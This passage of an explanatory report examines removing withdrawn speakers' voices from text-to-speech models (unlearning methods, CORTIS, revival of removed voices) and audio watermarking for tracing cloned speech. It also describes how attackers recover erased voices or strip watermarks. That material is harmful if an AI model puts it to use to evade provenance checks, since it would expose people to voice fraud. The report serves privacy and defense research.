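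With 100 forget speakers, even the best method reaches only 0.64. For the retain speakers, word error rate rises from 2.9% to 3.7% and similarity falls from 0.87 to 0.78. A service that removed 100 people this way would make its product noticeably worse for other customers without protecting the people it removed.

Voices absent from the training data were easier to suppress. For a single speaker, the best AUC was 0.99 when the voice was outside the training data and 0.95 when it was in it. For 15 speakers, the best AUCs were 0.81 and 0.77. The Teacher-Guided version with the triplet loss reached an AUC of 0.92 for one outside speaker with a word error rate of only 3.1%, so good separation doesn't always require damaged speech. These results are encouraging for withdrawal, which usually involves outside speakers.

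### Why crowding makes removal harder

Suppose Lopez and a man named Tom Reed have both withdrawn consent. If the model answers Lopez's recording in Reed's voice, it has protected her at his expense. Comparing the output only with Lopez's recording would miss this, so Lertpetchpun and colleagues introduced Forget Set Similarity, or FSSIM, which compares each output with the other people in the forget set. Avg-FSSIM is its average similarity to all of them. Max-FSSIM is its similarity to the closest one:

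Max-FSSIM = average over outputs u of [ max over s ≠ i of sim(e(u), b_s) ]

Here e(u) is the speaker embedding of the output, i is the person whose recording was the reference, and b_s is the average embedding of forget speaker s. If an output made from Lopez's recording scores 0.60, 0.65 and 0.91 against three other people who withdrew, its average is 0.72 and its maximum is 0.91. The maximum is above 0.86, the embedding model's default threshold for "same person", but the average hides this match.

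Max-FSSIM stayed at 0.91 for every trained method with 15 forget speakers, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that worst-case leakage remains unsolved. They may be right, but Max-FSSIM can't really support that conclusion here. As in the block-list tests, the unchanged model also scores 0.91 with 15 speakers, though nothing pushes its output toward anyone else's voice. With 100 it scores 0.94, and the filter with perfect knowledge matches it in both cases. With this embedding model, almost any voice has a close neighbor in the forget set, and a longer list makes one more likely. A matcher that separated strangers better would show whether the outputs really sound like other people who withdrew.

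The crowding is a plausible reason for the failure at 100. If three removed voices were at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, pushing an output away from 2 would move it toward 1 or 3. Real voice descriptions have many more dimensions, which give an output more directions to move in, but 100 people fill more of the space than one does, and the triplet loss pushes away from only one of them at a time. Forget speakers also end up closer to retain speakers, so the model has to make finer distinctions between recordings it should ignore and recordings it should follow.

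### Conflicting results on other models

Lee and colleagues got a much worse result from Teacher-Guided Unlearning than its inventors did. They ran the released code for both guided methods on F5-TTS to compare them with TruS, their own method of steering the model during generation.

| Model | Similarity, forget speakers | Similarity, retain speakers | Training time on two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
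| F5-TTS, unchanged | 0.657 | 0.678 | None |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.106 | 0.290 | 48 hours |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.510 | 0.549 | 430 hours |

The two teams used different embedding models, so 0.510 and 0.169 aren't on the same scale. But that can't explain the conflict, because the studies also differ in how the drop in similarity for forget speakers compares with the drop for retain speakers. On VoiceBox, similarity fell by 0.539 for forget speakers and by 0.018 for retain speakers. On F5-TTS, it fell by 0.147 and 0.129, so Teacher-Guided Unlearning made everyone's clones worse and hardly targeted the people it was meant to remove. Sample-Guided Unlearning did hide the forget speakers' voices, but it ruined cloning for everyone else.

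Lee and colleagues also do not appear to have cut the training short. In the 2026 paper, 10,000 steps of Teacher-Guided Unlearning on VoiceBox took 29 hours on two GPUs. At that speed, the 145,000 steps of the main 2025 experiment would take about 420 hours, close to the 430 that Lee and colleagues report, though the models and hardware differ.

The models themselves may be the reason. VoiceBox receives text aligned with the sound moment by moment, so the teacher's random voice can follow the exact timing of the forget speaker's recording. F5-TTS works without that alignment, which might make the teacher's speech a poorer target. The training data for F5-TTS are also more varied than the audiobooks Kim and colleagues used, and the settings in the released code were chosen for VoiceBox. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Nobody has yet tested these explanations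 separately.

A third result, on StyleTTS2, is closer to the pessimistic one. The Teacher-Guided version lowered similarity for one speaker from 0.88 to 0.77, with an AUC of 0.71. But this isn't a straightforward replication, because Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed the method to fit their model, taking the target from a permitted speaker instead of from a voice generated without a reference.

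The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues probably doesn't independently confirm the original result. It reports using Teacher-Guided Unlearning to remove one VoiceBox speaker, with a similarity of 0.164 for that speaker and 0.624 for retain speakers, and word error rates of 2.5% and 2.3%. All four figures are identical to those for one speaker in the 2025 paper, so they probably come from the same run. Three of the four authors also worked on the original. The 2025 paper itself has better supporting evidence. The team trained VoiceBox again on a different collection of speech and removed ten speakers from the resulting model. Similarity fell from 0.503 to 0.184 for those ten and from 0.610 to 0.548 for retain speakers, a bigger loss for retain speakers than in the main experiment.

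Teacher-Guided Unlearning seems to work on VoiceBox, but few services run that model, and the method would need testing on any other model before anyone could assume it works there.

The guided methods can remove speakers outside the training data, at least from VoiceBox, although Lee and colleagues also write that these methods "cannot handle unseen individuals". In the 2025 paper, similarity for one such speaker fell from 0.678 to 0.186 after removal, while similarity for retain speakers stayed at 0.630. One speaker is weak evidence, but the StyleTTS2 results also suggest this, and Lee and colleagues tested the guided methods only on speakers from the training data. They are right that every new request requires more training, which is a serious practical objection. At 29 hours per request, a service with one pair of GPUs could process about 300 people a year, and each new removal can restore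 voices removed earlier.

### Whether a removed voice can return

In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether someone with the changed weights could recover the removed voices by training the model further on recordings of those speakers. With plenty of speech from each speaker, the model fully regained the voices but lost most of its ability to imitate anyone else. With about a minute from each, it did not regain the voices and got worse overall.

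They conclude that the original model can't be restored. They argue that the attacker has only built a synthesizer for particular speakers, which the attacker could have done with any other speech model. That is true, but it won't reassure Lopez. Someone who wants to fake her voice doesn't care whether the model can still imitate other people, and as an audiobook narrator she has hours of clean speech in circulation. The failure with short samples is more encouraging, since a fraudster often has little audio of the victim. But that result comes from one way of training on ten speakers at once, and a determined attacker would try others.

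Suppression can also vary without any attack. When Kim and colleagues changed a setting that controls how strongly the model follows its inputs, the similarity of forget speakers ranged from 0.169 to 0.265. These values are all in the range for strangers, but a developer should test a removal at every setting that users can choose.

People can also try to recover a removed voice in other ways, such as by manipulating the model's inputs or its internal activations. Kim and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call resistance to these attempts "an important open problem", and Lertpetchpun and colleagues also leave recovery tests to future work. Until somebody runs those tests, a low similarity score shows how the model behaves in ordinary use but is weak evidence of whether someone could deliberately undo the removal.

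Removing a speaker's voice from the model itself matters more for models that anyone can download than for a hosted service, whose customers can't access the weights. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, so it would have to remove the voice before the first release, when hardly anyone outside the company knows there is a model to object to.

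## Keeping a voice removed as requests accumulate

The operator of a hosted service can change its model after release, but it will have to do so repeatedly as speakers withdraw consent at different times. It can't wait for all the requests to arrive before acting, because the GDPR normally allows only a month to respond to each one.

In their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues removed all the chosen speakers in one round of training. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when requests arrive one at a time. They assumed that the service doesn't know who will ask next, and they required it to delete each person's recordings and all earlier versions of the model after processing the request.

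### How a removed voice comes back

The team removed three speakers from VoiceBox one after another, starting each new removal from the model the previous one had produced. Teacher-Guided Unlearning trains the model to answer a removed speaker's recording in a random voice. With this method, the similarity between the model's output and the first speaker's voice fell from 0.721 to 0.164, but it rose back to 0.612 after the second removal. Similarity to the second speaker's voice also rose, from 0.198 to 0.546, after the third.

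Two real recordings of one person rarely score below 0.46 on this embedding model, so both removals had failed. Kim and colleagues write that each new removal "fully revives" the earlier speakers. The first speaker regained about 80% of the lost similarity, so "fully" is a slight overstatement, but the difference would matter little to Lopez.

Other existing methods did no better overall:

| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Retain speakers, after request 3 |
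|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.649 |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| Update normalization | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Selective fine-tuning | 0.154 | 0.482 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

Update normalization penalizes large changes to the weights. Selective fine-tuning changes only the 30% of weights that matter most to the current removal. Both come from research on image generators. Adding them to Teacher-Guided Unlearning delayed the return of a removed voice by one removal request at best.

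Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the training that preserves other voices. Each round trains the model to ignore recordings of the person being removed and to imitate the voices in everyone else's. VoiceBox generalizes this imitation to people who weren't in its training data, which is why it can clone strangers. During Reed's removal, the model is no longer trained to ignore Lopez, so the imitation generalizes to her voice again.

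They didn't test this by leaving out the protective training, but the results are consistent with it. Sample-Guided Unlearning was the only existing method that kept the first speaker removed, and it also did by far the most damage to everyone else's clones. *CATA* (2026) describes a similar effect in classifiers, where accuracy on a removed class partly recovers after later removals.

### Deleted recordings and lasting removal

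To keep Lopez's voice removed, the service could train the model to ignore her again whenever someone else withdraws, but this requires the recordings she asked it to delete. Kim and colleagues call this the data retention paradox. The service must either break its promise to delete the recordings or risk bringing her voice back.

The dilemma is less strict than they suggest, because Lopez could let the service keep her recordings for this purpose alone, much as she might agree to a template for a block list. Still, the service would accumulate clean speech from people who objected to being cloned.

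Testing raises the same problem, because to find out whether Lopez's voice has returned, the service has to give the model a recording of her and measure the result. The researchers had such recordings, but a service that deleted everything wouldn't. A service could ask removed speakers for permission to keep one short test clip, or invite them to send a new one from time to time.

### Restricting each update

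Kim and colleagues propose CORTIS (Cumulative ORThogonal Identity Suppression), a method that needs no old recordings. It removes voices with Teacher-Guided Unlearning, but restricts which weights the training can change and in which directions.

The service first measures how much each weight matters to the new removal, using Fisher information. For a weight w and a loss L, this is the average squared gradient:

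F(w) = average of (∂L/∂w)²

A high value means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the loss. For removal number i, CORTIS divides the new speaker's value by the highest value among the retain speakers (F_R) and all earlier removals:

score(w) = (F_i + ε) / (max(F_R, F_1, …, F_{i−1}) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two weights each have a value of 8 for Reed's removal. The highest other value is 2 for the first weight and 16 for the second, because the second mattered a great deal to Lopez's removal. Ignoring ε, their scores are 4 and 0.5. CORTIS trains only the 30% of weights with the highest scores, so it would favor the first and probably leave the second unchanged.

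Some weights will matter to both removals, so CORTIS also limits the direction of change. During each removal it saves the gradients at regular intervals and condenses them into at most 40 main directions. Before the next removal, it combines the most heavily used directions from all earlier ones into a matrix U, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If δ is the change that a training step makes to the weights, CORTIS replaces it with

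δ − U Uᵀ δ

In words, it subtracts the part of the change that lies along the earlier directions. For example, suppose the only stored direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the change is (2, 1). The part along the stored direction has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the stored direction. Reed's training then can't move the weights back along the direction that removed Lopez's voice.

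### Five removals in a row

| After request | Highest similarity of any removed speaker | Retain speakers' similarity | Retain speakers' word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.602 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.553 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.557 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.562 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.527 | 2.7% |

After three requests, and again after five, all the removed speakers scored below 0.18, well within the range for strangers. Much of this was due to the projection. Without it, the first two speakers rose to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request, above the 0.32 that Kim and colleagues treat as the limit for a forgotten voice.

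The effect on other speakers is more worrying. Retain similarity fell from 0.602 after the first removal to 0.527 after the fifth, though Kim and colleagues call it nearly flat. If it kept falling at that average rate, it would drop below 0.46, their minimum for a retained voice, at the ninth request. This is only a rough projection because the decline is uneven, but a service may get nine requests in a day.

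The results also depend on the number of directions saved per removal, in a way that's hard to explain. After three requests, retain similarity was 0.568 with 20 directions, 0.476 with 30, and 0.557 with 40. The middle setting did worst, so the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The team generated every test clip three times but doesn't describe repeating the training.

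There are also reasons to expect trouble with a long sequence of removals. Each removal trains 30% of the weights, so no more than three could use entirely separate sets. Kim and colleagues compared the sets for their five speakers and found that any two shared between 5% and 20% of the weights they covered together. Two random selections of 30% would share about 18% (0.09/0.51), so some pairs were no more separate than chance would make them, although Kim and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that the removals stay separate. The matrix U also has a fixed maximum size, which keeps the computation in each training step from growing but means that a hundredth removal would have to share the space with ninety-nine others.

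The five voices were also quite different, with no pair scoring above 0.233 for similarity, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people with similar voices, such as two sisters, withdraw. Kim and colleagues tested CORTIS only on VoiceBox, and nobody deliberately tried to recover the removed voices.

### What the service still has to keep

CORTIS lets the service delete Lopez's recordings, but not everything computed from them. The service keeps the Fisher values from her removal, the saved directions, and a measure of how heavily the training used each direction. The score uses only the highest earlier Fisher value for each weight, so the service could store somewhat less by keeping a running maximum instead of a separate list for every person.

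It's unclear how much the stored directions reveal about a speaker. They come from gradients, and *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) showed that gradients can expose what someone said and who was speaking. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) found that weights trained on a person's speech could be used to identify their accent almost perfectly, but their gender only about as well as chance. Neither paper examined CORTIS, whose condensed directions may reveal much less. Until somebody tests this, the service should protect these files as personal data and mention them when it tells Lopez what it has deleted.

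Methods that avoid retraining still require stored data. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) lets people opt out of having their speech transcribed, but stores an embedding of each person who does. TruS, the steering method from Lee and colleagues, never changes the weights, so one request can't undo another, but it also needs stored embeddings.

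The service must also delete the original model, which can still clone every removed speaker. Engineers usually keep old versions in case an update goes wrong, so deleting the original means losing a backup. Kim and colleagues also tried removing each speaker separately from the original model and merging the results. That approach requires keeping the original, and it worked worse, leaving the third speaker at 0.563.

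Replacing the model is harder still. A model trained from scratch could clone Lopez and Reed again, and directions saved from the old weights would not work in the new ones, so the service would need their recordings again. Speech models also don't last long. Mistral AI's *Voxtral TTS* documentation lists the company's March 2026 model as deprecated since October 31 and recommends a successor. A service that replaces its model every year would have to keep the recordings of everyone on its removal list or ask them for new ones each time.

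### The time each request takes

The third CORTIS removal took 3.5 hours on two Nvidia A100 processors. At that speed, a service working around the clock could handle 205 requests in a 720-hour month. The first removal takes longer because it needs 10,000 training steps. The paper gives both 3,000 and 1,000 steps for later removals, but only 1,000 fits the 3.5-hour figure, since 3,000 steps would take 7.3 hours at the reported 8.76 seconds per step.

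Ordinary Teacher-Guided Unlearning takes 29 hours per request, so it can handle only 24 a month. Retraining on everyone removed so far takes longer with each person added, and took 87.5 hours for the third request. The first six requests would take about 610 hours, and the seventh couldn't be finished in the same month.

A service can't process CORTIS requests in parallel, because each removal starts from the model the last one produced. More processors could only make each removal faster. A service that received 300 requests a month and completed 205 would have 1,140 people waiting after a year, and the newest would wait more than five months.

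Collecting a week's requests and removing all those speakers together might reduce the training needed, and would mean fewer updates that could revive old voices. Kim and colleagues define a request so that it can cover several people, but they tested CORTIS with only one at a time. Batching may not reduce training by much. The main 2025 experiment used 145,000 steps to remove ten speakers, while the 2026 paper used 10,000 to remove one, though neither experiment was designed to find the shortest training that works. The service would also have to keep the recordings until the batch runs. It can still disable the voice IDs at once and, if the speakers agree, use a block list to refuse new uploads.

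### Weights that anyone can download

None of this affects copies that people have already downloaded, and Lopez's voice might return even in a new version that removes it. If training on other voices can revive a removed one, someone who fine-tunes the new version for an innocent purpose, such as adding a language, might bring Lopez's voice back without knowing it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

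Recalling a voice model achieves little once others have copied it. Microsoft released a speech model called VibeVoice on August 25, 2025, and took down the code on September 5, after people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to its *VibeVoice* project page. By then a third party had backed up the code and the models, as that party's *VibeVoice* (2025) notice states. The withdrawal was also partial, since Microsoft still offered the weights of a smaller version in 2026.

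Several developers have instead withheld the encoder, the part that converts a reference recording into a form the model can use. Users can then choose only from voices the developer has converted. Kyutai (2025), a French AI lab, released its Kyutai TTS model this way in July 2025 "to prevent abuse" and provided a catalog of hundreds of voices. For a later VibeVoice model, Microsoft also supplied voices only in converted form and asked users who wanted others to contact its team. On its *MegaTTS 3* page, ByteDance invites users to submit clips of up to 24 seconds, which it converts after checking them for safety problems.

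Mistral AI went further toward separating the open model from the cloning service. Its *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* page offers weights with 20 preset voices and directs customers who want another voice to the company's platform. The public weights lack the encoder, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* guide. Mistral AI can therefore check consent, and act on its withdrawal, for every voice customers create on its platform.

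Withholding the encoder is probably the most useful of these measures, because it makes casual cloning much harder but leaves the speech model working. But by September 2025, a Hugging Face user had posted a copy of MegaTTS 3 that included the missing encoder. Withholding the encoder also does little to protect the people in the catalog, because anyone can keep a copy of a converted voice after the developer deletes it.

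Other developers release the whole cloning system and rely on license terms, as Kyutai did in January 2026 with *Pocket TTS*, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Its terms prohibit cloning "without explicit and lawful consent", and users have to log in to review the conditions before downloading the weights, according to a copy of Kyutai's Hugging Face page. Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection also includes a version without cloning, which at one point had slightly more downloads than the full model (35,800 against 32,600). Terms like these won't stop a fraudster, but they could get honest users to honor a withdrawal if they required users to replace their copy whenever the developer removed a speaker, and if the developer notified them through their login accounts.

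*VoxCPM2* (2026) includes its encoder and can clone voices in 30 languages. Its developers released it in April under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use. As long as models like this are available, a voice that one developer has carefully removed can still be cloned with another developer's model.

People who offer their voices for publication face the same limit, and Kyutai warns them about it. Volunteers can donate a short recording to its public catalog, under terms that let anyone copy and reuse it. If a donor withdraws, Kyutai (2025) promises to try to remove the recording from its internal databases and "any pending release", but the promise doesn't cover copies that other people have already downloaded.

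## Watermarks that identify cloned speech

A speaker who withdraws consent can't take back speech that a service has already generated in their voice, but a watermark can help find it. An audio watermark is a faint signal that software adds to a recording. A matching detector can pick it up, though people can't hear it. Many watermarks also carry a payload, a short string of bits that can stand for a voice ID, a customer's account or a date.

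A watermark can help trace a suspicious clip if the clip came from a system that marks its output, but it doesn't prevent cloning. Suppose Maria Lopez, who withdrew her consent on March 9, 2027, hears an advertisement in her voice in April. Her clone sounded the same in February as in late March, so a speaker match can't date the clip, but the watermark's payload can if it identifies the request that produced the audio. If Northside Books made that request in February, the service generated the audio while her consent held, and she and Northside have to settle whether the advertisement may keep running. If the request was made on March 20, the service failed to shut the voice off. If the check finds no watermark, somebody may have used another system, or editing may have removed the signal.

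The most useful payload is probably the number of an entry in the service's log. That entry can hold the exact time, the account and the consent record. If the payload is too short to number every request, the service can give Lopez's voice a new number each time her consent changes.

Platforms can also run the detector on uploads to find copies that Lopez wants taken down. An alternative is a fingerprint, which adds nothing to the sound. Software computes it from the finished audio and looks it up in a registry. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested both on the same altered files, and fingerprints recognized more of the audio copies. But the service has to fingerprint everything it generates, and the risk of a wrong match increases as the registry grows. Using both makes sense, since each can catch copies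 that the other misses.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal was the first watermark designed to show which parts of a recording are synthetic. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, trained two neural networks together, a generator that makes the watermark and a detector that finds it. The generator takes in a recording s, a list of 16,000 numbers per second, and produces a watermark δ of the same length. Adding the two gives the marked recording:

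s_w = s + δ

The detector gives each of those numbers a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the watermark. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator marks a one-second clip.
2. The software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each. It restores the original sound in a stretch with a probability of 40%, and inserts silence, inserts another recording or leaves the stretch alone with a probability of 20% each. The detector therefore has to learn where the watermark starts and stops.
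3. The software distorts the clip with noise, an echo, a filter, a change of speed or a similar edit. It chooses the edits that the detector handles badly more often.
4. The detector scores the result, and the training adjusts both networks.

The detector's error is a cross-entropy loss. Write D_t for its score at moment t, and y_t for the right answer, which is 1 where the watermark is present and 0 elsewhere:

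L_loc = −average over t of [ y_t log D_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − D_t) ]

At a marked moment, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30.

The generator could minimize this loss by making the watermark loud, so several other losses penalize audible changes. AudioSeal introduces one that compares the loudness of the watermark and the speech in each frequency band and short time window, and penalizes the watermark most where it is loudest relative to the speech. It relies on auditory masking, the ear's inability to hear a quiet sound beneath a louder one at the same time and frequency. The loss therefore concentrates the watermark where the speech has the most energy. Listeners rated the marked clips 77 out of 100 and the originals 80, a difference smaller than the margin of error. They rated clips marked with WavMark, an earlier watermark, 72.

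To add a 16-bit payload, the generator stores two learned lists of numbers for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. It adds up the 16 lists that match the payload's bits and uses the sum to calculate δ. The detector has 16 extra outputs, one per bit, which it averages over the moments where it found a watermark. The service then picks the known payload that differs from the result in the fewest bits.

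Locating the watermark matters when somebody splices a cloned sentence into a real interview. San Roman and colleagues watermarked one second of a ten-second clip and measured how closely the section their detector flagged overlapped with that second. They report an overlap of 0.99 in the main text, but a table in the appendix gives 0.80 for what seems to be the same test. Both are much higher than WavMark's 0.35.

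### Voice numbers and false matches

A 16-bit watermark payload can distinguish 65,536 voices. A service with a million voices needs 20 bits. If a 16-bit payload also has to hold the month, six bits cover 64 months, and the other ten can distinguish only 1,024 voices.

Assigning every available number is risky because a single wrong bit would then match a clip to another customer's voice. If the detector reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 16 right in 85% of clips (0.99¹⁶). At 95% per bit, that falls to 44%. An error-correcting code can repair a few wrong bits, but it uses part of the payload.

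Attribution is much less dependable than detection. San Roman and colleagues write in their introduction that AudioSeal can attribute audio to one model among 1,000 almost perfectly, even after edits. With 10,000 possible payloads, however, it identified the wrong one for about 12% of the clips it detected, and the right one for only 56% of all clips. Those figures are averages over many kinds of edit, so accuracy should be higher for unaltered clips. A service still shouldn't accuse a customer based on a decoded payload alone.

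The opposite error is finding a payload in audio that has none. Suppose a service uses 32-bit payloads and declares a match if at least 28 bits agree with Lopez's number. On unmarked audio, each decoded bit should agree by chance half the time, so the probability of a false match is

P = [C(32,28) + C(32,29) + C(32,30) + C(32,31) + C(32,32)] / 2³²

where C(32,28) is the number of ways to choose which 28 bits agree. The sum is 35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1 = 41,449. Dividing by 2³², or about 4.29 billion, gives 0.0000097. A search of a million unmarked clips would produce about ten false matches, which one person could listen to in a few minutes. To get below one false match per million, the service would have to require 30 matching bits.

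That calculation covers a search for one number. If the service compared each clip with the numbers of 10,000 voices, nearly 10% of unmarked clips would match at least one by chance. The service should therefore check that a watermark is present before trying to identify the voice. AudioSeal has a separate output for detecting a watermark. This is necessary because, as Kazempourradi and colleagues point out, even a perfect 16-bit match happens by chance about 15 times in a million.

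The calculation also assumes that the decoder produces random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's decoder on 10,000 genuine clips and found that it produced 0 much more often than 1. If each bit had a 60% chance of being 0, a voice whose number was all zeros would get about 700 false matches per million clips instead of ten. A service should measure its false matches on real recordings and avoid numbers made up mostly of 0s or mostly of 1s.

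Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of audio. Kazempourradi and colleagues had 46 unmarked source clips. They calculate that a detector would need to process 3,688 independent recordings without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below one in a thousand.

### The watermarks in use

Google's SynthID has become the most widely shared watermark. Google DeepMind announced SynthID for images in August 2023, and by May 2026 it had marked the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. OpenAI, which had earlier used its own watermark in its Voice Engine cloning model, has put SynthID in supported audio since July 31, 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

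ElevenLabs adopted the SynthID watermark in June 2026, beginning with text-to-speech by free users. In *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, it announced an extension to all subscriptions and audio products during July. Starting with free users was not ideal for people worried about clones, because instant cloning has been a paid feature. Audio that ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 doesn't carry SynthID, so the watermark can't identify older cloned speech.

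| Company | Watermark in speech | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Anyone, in the Gemini app, Search or Chrome; Google is also opening its separate detector to everyone |
| OpenAI | SynthID, in supported audio | Anyone, on a public website; developers, through an API |
| ElevenLabs | SynthID | Anyone with a free account |
| Resemble AI | Perth | Anyone who installs the open library |
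| Microsoft, personal voice | Its own | Customers have had to ask Microsoft for access |

Companies that use the same watermarking technology don't necessarily share a detector. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says its detector covers audio from Google and partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, but doesn't name ElevenLabs. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, other platforms can't detect ElevenLabs' watermarks, and its own tool can't detect theirs. Lopez might have to upload the same clip to several websites, and negative results from all of them would still prove little. OpenAI's tool rightly reports no conclusion when it finds nothing.

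A positive result can also mislead. If ElevenLabs' tool finds no watermark, it runs a classifier to judge whether the audio sounds like ElevenLabs' output, and it returns a positive result if either method does. ElevenLabs reports that the classifier has a precision of 99% and a recall of 80% on unmodified files, so one in a hundred of its positive results is wrong and it misses a fifth of the company's audio. Anyone using the result as evidence needs to know which method produced it. The company also says that speech from other developers' models on its platform generally has no watermark.

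With these public tools, Lopez can find out which company's system made a clip, but not which account or voice ID was used. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that each file gets its own pattern and that ElevenLabs can trace audio to the user who generated it. Perth can't support such a trace by itself because it carries no payload and signals only that a watermark is present. A service that can trace clips should offer to do so for speakers who have withdrawn consent. It could confirm that a clip used Lopez's voice and give the date without naming the customer, and it could take up the breach with the customer directly.

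### Signed metadata

Companies often combine a watermark with metadata, descriptive information stored in the file with the sound. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines a signed record called a manifest, which can list the product that made the file, when it was made, and later edits. The signature covers a cryptographic summary of the file, so software can detect later changes to the file or the manifest.

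A manifest can hold far more than 32 bits, and forging its signature would require the company's secret key. But the manifest is easily lost, because converting the file to another format or uploading it to a platform can strip it out, and anyone with the file can deliberately delete the metadata.

C2PA therefore also allows a "soft binding", a watermark or fingerprint that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. If a platform strips the metadata from Northside's audiobook, software could read the number in the watermark and fetch the manifest from a repository. In September 2026, the standard's list of soft-binding methods had 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. Fletcher hopes to see SynthID on it. Soft binding is useful when a speaker withdraws consent because the service can update the repository, though not the audio. For example, it could add to Lopez's entry that her consent ended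 on March 9. It should keep her name and contact details out of the public part, or anyone with a clip could look her up.

### Compression, neural codecs and re-recording

San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unwatermarked ten-second clips. The table shows how often AudioSeal and WavMark classified clips correctly after various edits. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

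| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 100% |
| White noise | 91% | 50% |
| Playing 25% faster | 99% | 50% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 98% | 51% |
| Removing high frequencies | 99% | 50% |
| Removing low frequencies | 61% | 100% |

AudioSeal's one bad result is less serious than it looks, because removing that much of the low frequencies also badly damages the speech. Overall, the figures somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, since the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit after seeing the scores, which a platform can't do.

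Kazempourradi and colleagues compared seven audio configurations under ten routine changes, such as MP3 and AAC compression, resampling and faint noise. AudioSeal had the best balance of sound quality, robustness, speed and cost. The ranking included only watermarks that kept at least 95% of their payload bits after ordinary MP3 compression. As the earlier calculation showed, a detector at exactly that level would misread at least one bit in more than half of all 16-bit payloads.

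Neither test included the hardest conditions. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tried 22 types of distortion, in 109 configurations, on nine watermarking schemes. They used clips of speech and singing from three collections, with more than 200,000 marked recordings in all. The distortions fell into three groups:

- digital edits, such as noise, compression, cutting and changes of pitch or speed
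- playing the audio through a loudspeaker and recording it again, at different distances and with different devices
- passing the audio through voice-conversion or text-to-speech models, 35 of which the team trained for the purpose

None of the nine watermarking schemes survived every distortion, and eight of the distortions were highly effective against all nine. The attackers in the experiment knew nothing about how the watermarks worked. None of the developers had shown that their watermark survived re-recording. This is a serious gap for voice clones, because the victim and the police may well hear a fraudster's call through different loudspeakers.

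A service can switch to a better watermark for new audio, as OpenAI did, though it must keep the old detector running for audio it has already marked. Wen and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that watermarking may not be a viable long-term protection because nobody can patch a watermark once it is in use. The text-to-speech tests also measure something slightly different from removal. If someone uses a marked clip of Lopez as the reference recording for another model, that model produces a new clone, and there is no particular reason to expect the first service's watermark in it.

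Neural codecs are the more pressing problem because ordinary software uses them. An MP3 encoder discards detail from a recording but keeps its general shape. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that a neural codec converts the sound into a compact learned description, rounds that description off, and has a network synthesize a new waveform from it. The codec learns to preserve what people can hear, so it may remove a watermark designed to be inaudible. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) states that existing watermarks added after generation fail under neural codecs and noise-removal software, both now routine in storing and transmitting speech.

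AudioSeal's 98% on EnCodec doesn't contradict this, because its networks are adapted from EnCodec, and other codecs reconstruct sound differently. A watermark trained to survive one neural codec can still fail on another. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) describes training against two efficient codecs at once, Mimi and SNAC, which gave promising results on codecs not used in training. *NeuMark* (2026) instead embeds the watermark in the codec's compressed representation of the speech, on the theory that the codec will then preserve the watermark along with the speech. CRAW adds an error-correcting code to recover some of the quality lost through robust training. All three report progress, but each team tested its own method, and an independent comparison on the same codecs would be more useful than another new design.

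### Removing and forging a watermark

The more an attacker knows, the easier it is to remove a watermark. San Roman and colleagues simulated attackers who had the detector, who could train a similar one, or who could only obtain marked samples. Attackers with the detector could raise its error rate by about 80 percentage points while the audio still sounded good. The others could not raise it much without noticeably degrading the sound. The team therefore advises keeping the detector's weights secret.

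This advice creates a problem, because a watermark is useful to speakers and journalists only if they can check for it. A website that returns a yes or no is a reasonable compromise, particularly if it limits how many files one person can test. Such limits don't protect developers who use the published version of AudioSeal, since anyone can download its detector. A service can use the same code to train its own generator and detector and keep both private.

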